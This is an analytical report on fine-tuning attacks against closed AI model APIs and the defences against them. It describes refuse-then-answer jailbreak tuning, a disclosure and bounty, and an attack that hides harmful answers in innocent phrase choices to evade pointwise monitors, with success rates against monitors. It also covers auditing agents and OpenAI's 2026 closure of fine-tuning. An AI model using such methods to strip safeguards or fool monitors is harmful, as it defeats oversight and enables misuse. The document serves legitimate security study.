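As in several earlier studies, the rates are a better measure of how often the model complies than of how dangerous its answers are. In one published example, the tuned GPT-4o answers a request for help with tax evasion by suggesting a separate bank account and a trust, which would teach little to a user who wanted to break the law.

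The attack's training data contained little for OpenAI's screen to detect. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 10.2% of the examples, barely more than the 9.8% it flagged in the public dataset from which the researchers made them. OpenAI still accepted the file, so either its screen for fine-tuning jobs was less sensitive than the public tool, as Qi and colleagues had suspected in 2023, or the company tolerated a fair number of flags.

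The tuned models also passed OpenAI's post-training evaluation. The researchers tested the attack with the same standing instructions that had accompanied the training examples. An evaluator who leaves out those instructions may see an ordinary refusal. Egler and colleagues had the same problem with many of the attacks they collected.

### The same results as a re-test of older attacks

To show how much stronger their attack was, the researchers ran older attacks on GPT-4o with the same number of examples and a single pass over them. The results also show what had happened to the 2023 weaknesses.

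| Training data for GPT-4o | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.6% |
| Openly harmful answers | 0% (OpenAI blocked it) |
| Persona devoted to obedience | 1.3% |
| Promise to help | 6% |
| Ordinary harmless data | 4.3% |
| Refusal followed by an answer | 57% |

In October 2023, openly harmful data, persona data and harmless public datasets had all weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but none of those results recurred here. Every older attack that wasn't blocked had a lower success rate on GPT-4o after fine-tuning than before. With only 300 requests, the drop from 8.6% to 6% could easily be chance. The drop to 1.3%, or about four requests, is less likely to be.

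Kazdan and colleagues guessed that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly than the original. A filter on answers would explain why rates fell below the starting point. One of their published examples offers some support, because the tuned GPT-4o gave its usual refusal and then only a notice that the content had been moderated. A filter may have removed the rest, though the model could also have written the notice itself.

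Other results are evidence against a strict filter as the explanation. In February 2025, FAR AI's jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o answered nearly every harmful request in plain language, and the researchers received the answers. A filter strong enough to bring the persona attack down to 1.3% should have blocked many of them. OpenAI's post-training evaluation doesn't explain the 1.3% well either, because it determines whether a customer receives a model but doesn't make a model that passes any safer.

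A smaller training budget is another possible explanation for the result on GPT-4o. The success of the persona data already depended heavily on the length of training in 2023. Egler and colleagues later trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on that data for many more passes and confirmed that the attack still worked through OpenAI's service in 2025. But on the open models, the older attacks had reached roughly their full strength by 1,000 examples. The budget could therefore explain the GPT-4o result alone only if OpenAI's training settings change a model less per example than the researchers' own settings did.

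The model had also changed. Qi and colleagues had published their persona examples in full, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o to refuse requests that used such a persona. It could also have mixed safety examples into customers' training jobs, which would lower the rate even after ordinary fine-tuning. Either measure would make initial refusals more common, and the new attack is designed to work despite them. This is speculation, since OpenAI has not described any such change, but it fits the results better than a filter on answers does.

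There is therefore good evidence that the older attacks, in their simple, cheap form, had stopped working on GPT-4o. The cause is also clear for attacks that used openly harmful data, which OpenAI blocked. FAR AI's re-test in July 2025 also found that the 2023 attacks no longer worked.

The persona data remained usable. Egler and colleagues mixed it into an ordinary public dataset, at 1% of the combined file, and used that file to jailbreak GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. When they ran the file through OpenAI's public moderation tool, it flagged some of the ordinary examples, including a harmless passage about death, but none of the persona examples.

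### The notice and the bounty

Kazdan and colleagues notified both vendors, and unlike most researchers in the earlier cases they published the dates. *Using Harmless Data to create Harmful AI*, their project page, gives this sequence for 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January | The researchers tell OpenAI |
| 23 January | They file a formal security bug with OpenAI |
| 5 February | They tell Anthropic |
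| 18 February | Anthropic acknowledges the issue |
| 21 February | OpenAI acknowledges the vulnerability and pays the bounty |

Anthropic responded 13 days after the first report, and OpenAI responded after 35. Both companies endorsed short statements confirming that they understood the vulnerability and had given permission to publish. The paper came out before the end of February, so OpenAI had at most six weeks' notice and Anthropic little more than three.

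That is well short of 90 days, but here the vendors had agreed to it. Their consent is hard to interpret, because a company might agree if it has a fix ready, considers the risk small, or knows that waiting will not produce a fix. The first explanation does not fit the project page, which announced the paper's release and stated that none of the safety mechanisms at either company blocked the tuned models "as of today".

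In *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment*, a post for ServiceNow, Dvijotham, Kazdan and Puri thanked OpenAI's security team for supporting coordinated disclosure. ServiceNow assured its customers that the OpenAI models in its products were not fine-tuned, and described itself as a partner of other companies working on AI security. One of the researchers also had a grant from OpenAI. These ties may have made it easier to reach the right people, which Rivasseau, who wrote to the vendors as an outsider, later found difficult.

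The bounty is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a vendor accepted a fine-tuning attack as a security flaw, at a time when some companies' bounty rules excluded jailbreaks. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a fix. When *No, of Course I Can!* appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, its summary repeated the success rates, the bounty and Anthropic's acknowledgement, but mentioned no fix. A fix for Claude might also have required work by Amazon, whose service had accepted the training data.

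OpenAI adjusted its checks during 2025 without announcing the changes. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, the forum thread about rejected training files, one customer complained that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after the customer had put time and money into preparing it. Such complaints suggest that screening became stricter, or at least different, but they can't show whether a report about one attack contributed to the change.

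### Whether the attack still worked after the bounty

Egler and colleagues provided a better test by repeating the attack later, in a study published in October 2025. They recreated the training data, used it to fine-tune GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, and confirmed that the resulting model gave harmful answers. OpenAI's defences did not block the fine-tuning job or the model.

The version of GPT-4.1 tested dates from 14 April 2025, more than seven weeks after OpenAI paid the bounty. OpenAI had therefore released a new model for fine-tuning that was vulnerable to an attack it had already acknowledged, using data built in the same way. This is stronger evidence of an inadequate fix than a successful variation would have been, because even a narrow fix aimed at the published method should have blocked this attack.

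A narrow fix also looks feasible. A vendor could reject files full of examples in which the model refuses a harmless question and then answers it, because honest customers have little reason to train on them. The AI agent that Egler and colleagues used to audit fine-tuned models recognised this pattern in the training data. It then put a harmful request to the original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 in the way the attacker would. The original refused, while the fine-tuned version refused and then complied.

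A basic audit of this kind cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average, so the expense would not have been much of an obstacle. The agent was too unreliable for a vendor to block customers based only on its results, but a vendor could have used it to choose which jobs a person should review.

Blocking this pattern would not have stopped other attacks that use harmless-looking data. In October 2025, Li and colleagues reported success rates between 95.7% and 98.5% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The same month, *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) described a different attack that uses entirely harmless data. It reached a 92% success rate on Llama-2-7B despite the defence that penalises changes to the first tokens, so an attacker can get past that defence without the refuse-then-answer pattern.

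Defences proposed since then may have the same limitation. Zloczower (2026) and three co-authors surveyed 15 recent methods for making models resist malicious fine-tuning. They found that the methods obscure or redirect the path to harmful behaviour but leave the behaviour itself in the model, and they built an adaptive attack to exploit this. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed attacks that didn't take the defence into account. The behaviour that such defences leave in place can be seen in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which, before any fine-tuning, gave a harmful answer 87% of the time when someone else had written an agreeable opening to its answer.

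## OpenAI's API, 2025: why checking examples one at a time cannot be enough

Each training example in the bounty-winning attack followed a recognisable pattern, with a refusal of a harmless question and then an answer. In February 2025, the month OpenAI paid the bounty, Davies and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford described an attack on OpenAI's service whose examples need not contain any such pattern. They designed it to support the general claim that a vendor cannot reliably stop fine-tuning attacks by judging each example and each answer by itself, however good its classifier is.

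### What a check on single items can detect

Pointwise detection judges each item by itself. A vendor can apply it to training examples or to exchanges with the finished model. OpenAI's data screen is pointwise even though it accepts or rejects whole files. OpenAI's guide said the screen rejects a file with "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", so the screen judges the examples one at a time and then counts the violations.

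Checking examples one at a time can miss information hidden in the choice between two ordinary phrases. As a harmless example, suppose a shop's chatbot randomly ends half its replies with "Happy to help" and half with "Glad to help". Someone who controls its training could teach it to use the first phrase when the answer to some yes-or-no question is yes, and the second when it is no. Each reply would then give one bit of information to anyone who knew the code. Nobody else could detect this from a single reply, because the original chatbot might have written either phrase.

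The same point can be put as a formula. Let *p(z)* be the probability of finding item *z* in an honest customer's data. Let *q(z)* be its probability in an attacker's data, as estimated by someone who doesn't know which phrase means yes. A detector *D* gives each item a 1 if it flags it and a 0 if it does not. The expected shares of flagged items are then

$$f = \sum_z p(z)\,D(z) \quad \text{(honest)}, \qquad t = \sum_z q(z)\,D(z) \quad \text{(attack)}$$

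If the attacker chose the meanings of the two phrases at random, *p* and *q* are identical, so *t* equals *f* for every possible detector. Neither a better classifier nor a stricter threshold would help. A file made up entirely of attack data would on average get no more flags than an honest one, so the attacker would not need to dilute it with ordinary examples. A vendor that knew the arrangement could check for it, but discovering it requires comparing many exchanges.

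Davies and colleagues needed two conditions to hold for a real attack. First, the vendor must permit some harmless requests that contain harmful text. Vendors have good reason to, since a newspaper may want a threatening letter translated and a forum may want abusive posts sorted. Second, the model's answers to such requests must vary in ways that look natural. Almost any language model meets this condition, because it chooses its words partly at random.

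The real attack matches honest data less exactly than the chatbot example does. Davies and colleagues required only that each answer comply with the vendor's policies and be reasonably likely to come from the original model. When they sampled from the original GPT-4o at a high temperature, the most common of the answers they needed appeared within about two tries on average, but the rarest took as many as 128. The attack therefore used some unusual answers more often than the original model would have.

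A vendor could flag answers that the original model would almost never write, but people fine-tune a model to change how it writes, so honest customers' files also contain many such answers. The detector might score the insurer's letters as more unusual than the attacker's data.

Halawi and colleagues expected attackers and vendors to keep overtaking each other as codes and classifiers improved. Davies and colleagues thought attackers had the advantage, because a vendor that uses only pointwise checks will lose to this kind of attack.

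### The test on OpenAI's service

To measure the attack, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions with four possible answers each, one set about improvised explosive devices and the other about stealing copyrighted material. Models would answer some forbidden questions even without the attack, so the researchers added an open statement of harmful intent to every question. They then used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to reveal the answers through variations in innocent-looking replies, and tested the models on new questions, 61 about explosives and 39 about copyright.

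They built two versions of the attack, each pairing the question with a different harmless request. For comparison, they trained the models on both codes from the encoded-data attack of 2024. OpenAI's screen accepted all the data except the explosives questions in the second code, which still contained some recognisable words.

Because OpenAI's screen let both versions through, the researchers built stronger monitors by prompting o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One looked for violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models, and the other for anything suspicious, including signs that a user was trying to bypass a safety mechanism. The monitors were right 93% to 100% of the time on the data the researchers used to develop them.

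The table shows how often the tuned GPT-4o gave the correct answer without being blocked. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Attack | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent-looking data, first version | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Innocent-looking data, second version | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
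| Encoded data, first code | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Encoded data, second code | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

The monitors blocked at least about two-thirds of the encoded exchanges but almost none of those from the first version of the new attack. The samples are small (98.4% is one wrong answer in 61), but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The monitors could have done better against the codes. Their instructions never defined "suspicious", and the researchers expected a stricter monitor to flag nearly every encoded exchange. When they replaced o1-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new monitor decoded some of the requests and identified their content as harmful. A stronger monitor can therefore detect harmful content hidden in a code, but this ability doesn't help with natural replies to permitted requests, which contain nothing to decode.

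The monitor for suspicious behaviour did flag some uses of the second version of the new attack. Davies and colleagues considered these flags errors, because the monitor was meant to judge only the reply but had reacted to harmful text in the request. A vendor might welcome such errors when they stop an attacker, but it would also have to accept them when they flag a legitimate customer, such as the newspaper with the threatening letter.

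The argument is weakest where it requires vendors to permit harmful text in harmless requests. To simulate OpenAI banning such text from training data but still allowing it in later requests, the researchers trained GPT-4o only on ordinary general-knowledge questions. The attack still carried over to harmful questions. Without a monitor, it scored between 69.2% and 98.4%, depending on the version and subject. A vendor could stop these particular attacks by refusing every request that contained harmful text, but it would lose customers who translate, moderate or study such material.

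### What the attack cannot do, and whether OpenAI knew

Choosing one of four answers conveys only two bits of information, and the attacker must write the four options. The researchers kept only questions on which several leading models agreed, so the scores measure how reliably the attack extracts an answer rather than how much a criminal would learn. They warned that some answers to the explosives questions might be wrong.

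They outlined a way to get longer answers by sending many requests that each reveal a small piece, but they did not test it and thought the model might become less capable. A 1,500-character reply would take 1,500 requests if each revealed one character. A vendor could look for that much repetitive traffic, but would not see the pattern in any single exchange.

Davies and colleagues did not consider this the most practical attack, and expected it to add no risk in the short term. That seems right for early 2025, when attackers could get whole answers in plain language from jailbreak-tuned models. The result matters more for a vendor deciding which defences to invest in, because this attack would still have worked if OpenAI had improved its pointwise checks enough to catch every other known attack.

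Davies and colleagues don't appear to have said publicly whether they told OpenAI before publishing. In a short summary for the Institute's website, they called for stronger safeguards but did not mention notifying the company. They withheld the explosives questions, which other researchers could request, and planned to release the copyright ones. Early notice would have let OpenAI block the two published versions of the attack. OpenAI could do less about the general problem, because the same argument applies to any natural variation in a model's answers, and an attacker can switch to a different variation.

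By the end of 2025, the paper had a narrower title and a clearer recommendation. The NeurIPS version, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), recommends concentrating research on "multi-point defences", methods that judge many items together.

### Looking for patterns across examples

A suspected pattern can be confirmed with little data. If the shop chatbot's closing phrase matches the answer to a yes-or-no question in all 40 replies, the odds of a coincidence are about one in a trillion. A vendor could test a million possible arrangements on every file and still expect a false match in only about one file in a million.

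Guessing the right arrangement is harder. The signal might be in a phrase, the length of a reply, its style, or which of several correct facts the model mentions. Honest customers' files also contain many consistent links between questions and answers, because teaching such links is the purpose of fine-tuning. The insurer, for example, may want one closing phrase for car claims and another for house claims. A vendor that found this pattern would still have to decide whether it had an innocent purpose.

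Attackers can also make the pattern less regular. Davies and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini to use several different wordings for each answer choice. It still learned the arrangement with nine wordings per choice, and its accuracy barely fell. Mixing in unrelated data would hide the pattern further. But Davies and colleagues did not build a detector that compares examples, so nobody knows how much these changes would hinder one.

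A vendor can also look for traces that training leaves in the model. *CANARY* (2026) compares a tuned model's internal activity with the original's. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into more interpretable features, to filter out changes in style and isolate changes related to safety. The method needs no labelled examples of harmful models, which would be useful against an attack the vendor has never seen.

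*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* showed that probes can detect encoded requests sent to open models. Davies and colleagues listed probes among the defences to test against their attack. A probe might detect that the model was working out the answer to a harmful question. But if it reacted only to harmful text in the request, it would flag the newspaper too.

Access to the training data can make detection much easier. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to secretly serve one party in certain situations. When between about 3% and 12.5% of the training data was harmful, five methods that questioned the models with fixed tests caught at most 3.3% of cases. Monitoring the training data caught these models because a single flagged example was enough to start an investigation. That would not work against the attack by Davies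 and colleagues, because a screen that checks examples one at a time would find none to flag.

### An AI agent as auditor

In October 2025, Egler and colleagues tested an auditing agent that takes a broader approach, investigating a fine-tuning job much as a person would. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with no extra training and only general instructions that did not describe particular attacks. The researchers did not use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with encoded text and some dangerous subjects.

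The agent can read individual training examples and have other models read the whole file in sections and summarize it. It can ask the original and tuned models the same question and compare their answers, and it can write and run code, for instance to encode a question. It can also run the standard benchmark of harmful requests, either as written or adapted to what it has learned from the data. If the agent finds a suspected trigger in the file, it can add the trigger to every request. A basic audit took about 24 steps and ended with a risk score from 0 to 10. The vendor chooses the score at which to raise an alarm.

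The eight harmful models covered most of the attacks known at the time. Two had learned codes, one had learned to refuse and then answer, and one had been given the obedient persona from 2023. Another had trained on a file in which persona data made up only 1%. Two more had trained on insecure programming code, one with a backdoor and one without, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The last had trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model, which can pass on some of that model's behaviour.

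The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at three different false positive rates.

| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
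| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless, because the agent had no basis for choosing questions. Reading the data gave the agent ideas about what to test, and the adapted benchmark let it test them thoroughly. The summaries let the agent find the harmful 1% in an otherwise ordinary file, which it usually missed when it read only a few examples.

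The last two rows of the table show that the best result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, is fragile. With a 5% false alarm rate, the ability to run code made almost no difference (59.5% against 60.1%). With a 1% rate, it seemed to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%. Code is unlikely to have such different effects at the two rates. More likely, a few harmless models got very high scores in one set of audits. Since a 1% rate allows just one false alarm in this study, one or two extra high scores would force the researchers to set a threshold that most harmful models did not reach. A vendor should not rely on the 56.2% figure until someone has tested the agent on many more honest jobs.

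Combining several audits gave a steadier result. Ten agents with access only to the training data and the two models investigated each job independently, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. Together they caught 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. But the combined audit would cost somewhat more than $10 per job, much more than it costs to train some of the earlier attacks and many honest jobs.

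The agent detected both codes, although the second was harder because it had to track the order of words across long passages. It had the most trouble with the number sequences. When it flagged them, it was often because it mistook an instruction to give only numbers for a jailbreak. The study did not include the attack by Davies and colleagues, but the number sequences are the most similar of the eight attacks it tested, because their examples contain no hint of what the model will learn. The result suggests that the agent would struggle when no single example gives it a hypothesis to test.

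Some of the false alarms came from differences over what counts as harm. The agent gave high scores to a model trained on links between proteins and diseases because it took the model's answers for false medical information. It was also suspicious of a dataset of insecure code written for teaching. An agent skilled enough to jailbreak a tuned model might also jailbreak a harmless one and wrongly attribute the result to its training, which Egler and colleagues acknowledged as a limit of their approach.

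An attacker who knows about the auditor can prepare for it, for example by adding material to distract it or to tell it that the file is safe. The researchers' attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they thought a more skilled attacker might succeed. An attacker could also try again. If each harmful job had a 56.2% chance of detection, independently of the others, an attacker who submitted three would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past the auditor. A vendor would need to investigate the account after the first alarm rather than just block the job.

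### How many alarms would be true

The value of an alarm depends on how rare malicious jobs are. If π is the share of jobs that are malicious, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a vendor runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are malicious. The full audit would catch 56.2% of the ten, or between five and six. It would also raise false alarms for 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Only about one in 19 of the roughly 106 alarms would be true.

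| Audit | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, 1% false alarms | 1.9 | 100 | 1.9% |
| All tools, 1% false alarms | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| All tools, 5% false alarms | 6.0 | 500 | 1.2% |

If the vendor blocked every job that raised an alarm, it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. Having a person review those jobs would be better. At an hour each, 106 reviews would take one employee less than three weeks, and the reviewer would find more than half of the malicious jobs without looking at the other 9,900. The vendor would still need a way to decide each case, and honest customers would have to wait.

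Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% is not worthwhile, because it adds about 400 false alarms and, on average, less than half a true one. For half of all alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,800 without any loss of detection. A vendor could not confirm such a low rate with 100 audits of five harmless models. To be reasonably sure of it, the vendor would need to audit more than 5,000 different harmless jobs, even if none of them raised a false alarm.

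The actual false alarm rate could be much higher or lower than 1%. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or between three and 540 false alarms in the example. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because the audits covered only five models. But Egler and colleagues chose difficult harmless cases, and most customers' files are probably easier to recognise as honest.

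The figure of ten malicious jobs is invented, since vendors do not appear to publish such numbers. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, more than a third of the alarms would be true. A service that screened its customers more loosely might therefore get a higher share of true alarms from the same auditor, though the auditor would also miss more attackers.

### Whether vendors use these methods

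No vendor appears to have said publicly that it investigates fine-tuning jobs with an AI agent, compares training examples to find hidden patterns, or probes the internal activity of fine-tuned models. Egler and colleagues cited OpenAI and Microsoft as companies that evaluate models after fine-tuning, but those companies describe tests for fixed categories of harm rather than investigations that adapt to each file. Some vendors may use defences they have not announced.

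Egler and colleagues thought their agent wasn't ready for commercial use because attackers could still evade it so often. They wanted to let it see the model's internal activity, investigate for longer and hold conversations of more than one turn, and to make it cheaper to run. They released the code, and one of them worked at Anthropic, so vendors could at least test the method on their own customers' jobs, which would include far more than five harmless examples.

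## OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning in 2026

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which researchers had been attacking since 2023. The closure is in stages, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of models and features it is retiring. The table also includes the shutdown dates of the models that customers had tuned.

| Date | What changes |
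|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer create jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can create new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, with all their tuned versions |

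As of early December 2026, active customers can still train models, and OpenAI lists job creation as "restricted access" until 6 January. The 14 January shutdown was still scheduled as of 4 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

OpenAI's notices were confusing about how long tuned models would last. The company wrote that they would run until their base model was "deprecated", but it defines a model as deprecated once it has announced the model's retirement. By that definition, tuned GPT-4.1 models should have stopped on 14 October, when OpenAI announced the January shutdown. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one developer told another that OpenAI must mean the date when the base model is switched off. OpenAI now lists tuned models on the same shutdown schedule as their base models,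 which confirms this reading.

The October announcement gave customers three months' notice. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted the difference and that OpenAI had given no reason for it. A safety concern could explain the short notice, but the short notice alone is weak evidence of one.

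Because of the two January dates, customers have little reason to start a fine-tuning job now. A model trained on 5 December will run for 40 days at most, and one trained on 6 January for eight. Customers also can't use their training data to fine-tune a newer OpenAI model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models, but its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only the GPT-4.1 family as tunable.

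### The reasons OpenAI gave

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the main passage of the email in which OpenAI explained the closure to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats and that prompting was now "cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

OpenAI changed its view quickly. In a 2025 report for businesses, it had made fine-tuning one of its seven lessons for adopting AI and compared it to having a suit tailored. But its explanation is plausible, because many customers used fine-tuning to get a consistent style or format, and a model that follows written instructions well can often provide that without training. The insurer, for example, could put its style guide and a few sample letters in the prompt.

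Some customers disagreed. One who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote on the forum that prompts and retrieved documents were not enough to keep a personality consistent.

Others suspected that OpenAI closed the service because it was short of computing power. Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) grouped the closure with that of Sora, OpenAI's video model, and said it would make sense if OpenAI was very short of processors. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* made a similar guess. Neither had inside information. Their guess is compatible with OpenAI's account, since a company short of computing power would look first to cut services that fewer customers need.

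OpenAI did not present the closure as a response to jailbreaks, either on its deprecations page or in the part of the email that Sawers quotes. The timetable also looks more like a commercial wind-down than a security fix. Existing customers could still train models for eight months, and finished models kept running. If OpenAI had been trying to stop an attack, it would more likely have suspended new jobs for everyone, as its policy on safety concerns would have allowed.

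The attacks may still have made the service less worth keeping. OpenAI had to screen files, evaluate every tuned model and deal with customers whose jobs failed, and some attacks got through anyway. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have said publicly that the attacks influenced the decision to close it, so this is a guess.

### What the closure does to the weakness

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the closure stops new attackers more completely than any of its earlier defences. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to train one on any data, whether openly harmful, encoded or harmless-looking. This also stops them from using the attack by Davies and colleagues, which no check on single examples could reliably detect. But the closure turns away every honest newcomer too, so for new organisations the detection rate and the false positive rate are both, in effect,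 100%.

The rules for existing customers provide much weaker security. OpenAI decided who could continue based on recent use, whereas in 2024 it had limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to partners it trusted. Recent use is a sensible way to identify customers whom a sudden closure would hurt, but it isn't evidence of good intentions. A malicious customer still using a jailbroken model in the summer of 2026 would have met the requirement, just as the insurer did.

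That customer also keeps the jailbroken model until OpenAI shuts down its base model. OpenAI's continuous safety evaluations may catch some jailbroken models, but one whose harmful behaviour depends on a trigger or a code will probably pass again.

Most of these models should be gone after 14 January 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it does not say whether that includes tuned versions. The closure covers only the self-serve platform. OpenAI's staff have also built custom models for large customers, and the company does not appear to have announced an end to that work. Building models this way gives OpenAI far more opportunity to ask what the data is for.

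None of this makes OpenAI's models better at keeping their refusals during fine-tuning. If the company later reopened the service with a newer model, it would have to choose from the same imperfect defences, and that model would presumably be more useful to an attacker than GPT-4.1.

The closure has a safety benefit for honest customers that OpenAI didn't mention. An insurer that moves its style guide into a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it avoids the accidental loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. Prompts can still make a model misbehave, but the customer no longer risks permanently damaging the model without noticing.

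### Models that outside researchers can no longer re-test

Outside researchers can no longer reproduce the earliest attacks. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, along with their base models, to shut down on 23 October 2026, citing greater reliability and a simpler choice of models. By November they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that they were shut down on schedule.

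An exact repeat of the GPT-3.5 Turbo study became impossible long before the closure. When Qi and colleagues published in October 2023, the current version of the model was the one from June 2023, which OpenAI shut down in September 2024. Egler and colleagues repeated the persona attack in 2025, so they almost certainly trained a later version.

The closure matters more for GPT-4, because the two re-tests of the 340 examples from Zhan and colleagues disagreed. A new test could not have shown what happened in late 2023, but it could have shown whether fine-tuning on new data of the same kind still removed GPT-4's refusals. Now only OpenAI can find out, if it has kept the weights and records of the earlier jobs.

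Few researchers can still test fine-tuning attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and they have only a little time left. The rule of 2 July shut out any organisation that had not recently used a tuned model. Research groups usually have no reason to keep querying a tuned model after a study ends, so many that reported these attacks have probably lost access. Researchers can still test attacks on open models such as Llama-2, but they cannot learn anything from those tests about the screens and evaluations that OpenAI ran.

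People outside OpenAI will also probably not find out whether the company ever fixed the attack for which it paid a bounty in February 2025. The attack still worked in the last known re-test, published that October. If OpenAI has since blocked it, outsiders have until 6 January to confirm that.

### What the safety checks cost honest customers

While the service was open, customers complained on developer forums that safety checks had stopped harmless jobs. These few anecdotes are weak evidence of how often this happened on such a large service. Outsiders cannot inspect the data, people whose jobs succeed rarely post about it, and OpenAI has not published how often its checks fail.

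Several complaints were about "refusals_v3", an automated test that OpenAI ran after training to see whether the tuned model still refused harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, developers tuning GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano reported that their jobs had stopped with an error in this test, in categories such as hate and illicit activity. One said that the training data was unrelated to those subjects and that the problem had not occurred the week before.

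A log in another thread, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows the sequence more clearly. In February 2026, a customer's GPT-4.1 mini job finished training after 47 minutes, and OpenAI's system created the new model. The moderation evaluation then failed three times because of an internal error, so the whole job failed. Developers reported the same fault in May, within days of the closure notice.

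These jobs failed because the test itself broke down, so they are not strictly false rejections, but the customer still ends up with no usable model and nothing in the data to correct. OpenAI's choice to withhold a model when the test cannot finish is defensible, because otherwise an attacker would benefit from any data that made the test crash. However, this policy requires the test to be very reliable, which it wasn't for some customers.

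The test's name marks it as a third version, which implies that OpenAI had revised it at least twice. It covers the damage that researchers first reported in 2023. This is some of the better evidence that OpenAI kept working on its defences after launch, though the company announced few changes.

*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the October 2025 thread about a dataset that had passed before, is a clearer case of a wrong verdict. The examples paired questions about analysing data with plans for the analysis, which seem harmless. In the reply about OpenAI's update, the customer was told to wait a day or two before retrying the rejected job. The fault seems to have been in OpenAI's evaluation, since it could be fixed without changing the data.

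Microsoft's customers had similar trouble with data screening. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* describes a customer who removed the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, but Microsoft's responsible AI (RAI) screen still rejected the rest. The data included dialogue from films and television, so the screen may have correctly flagged some of it as violent. The customer's stronger complaint was that Microsoft did not identify which rows had failed. Microsoft's sample error message names only the types of harm, such as violence or self-harm.

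More detailed messages would have helped these customers, but attackers would also have learned from them which examples to rewrite. A vendor could have given the detailed messages only to customers it had checked, or had a person review disputed files. Either would have cost money on a service where a job could cost a few dollars.

### Where customers can still tune closed models

Fine-tuning of closed models continued elsewhere after OpenAI's closure. The table gives the latest public information on each service, some of it from well before December 2026.

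| Service | Latest known status | Terms of access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Closing, as of November 2026 | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 | Data screening, evaluation in 13 categories, usage monitoring |
| Microsoft Foundry (OpenAI models) | Open in February 2026 | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini until the base model retires; GPT-4o models for existing customers | Data screening, evaluation before deployment |
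| Google's Vertex AI (Gemini) | Open in May 2026 | Business customers | No screening of training data in FAR AI's 2025 tests |
| Amazon Bedrock (Claude) | Open in May 2026 | Business customers | Data screening in FAR AI's 2025 tests |

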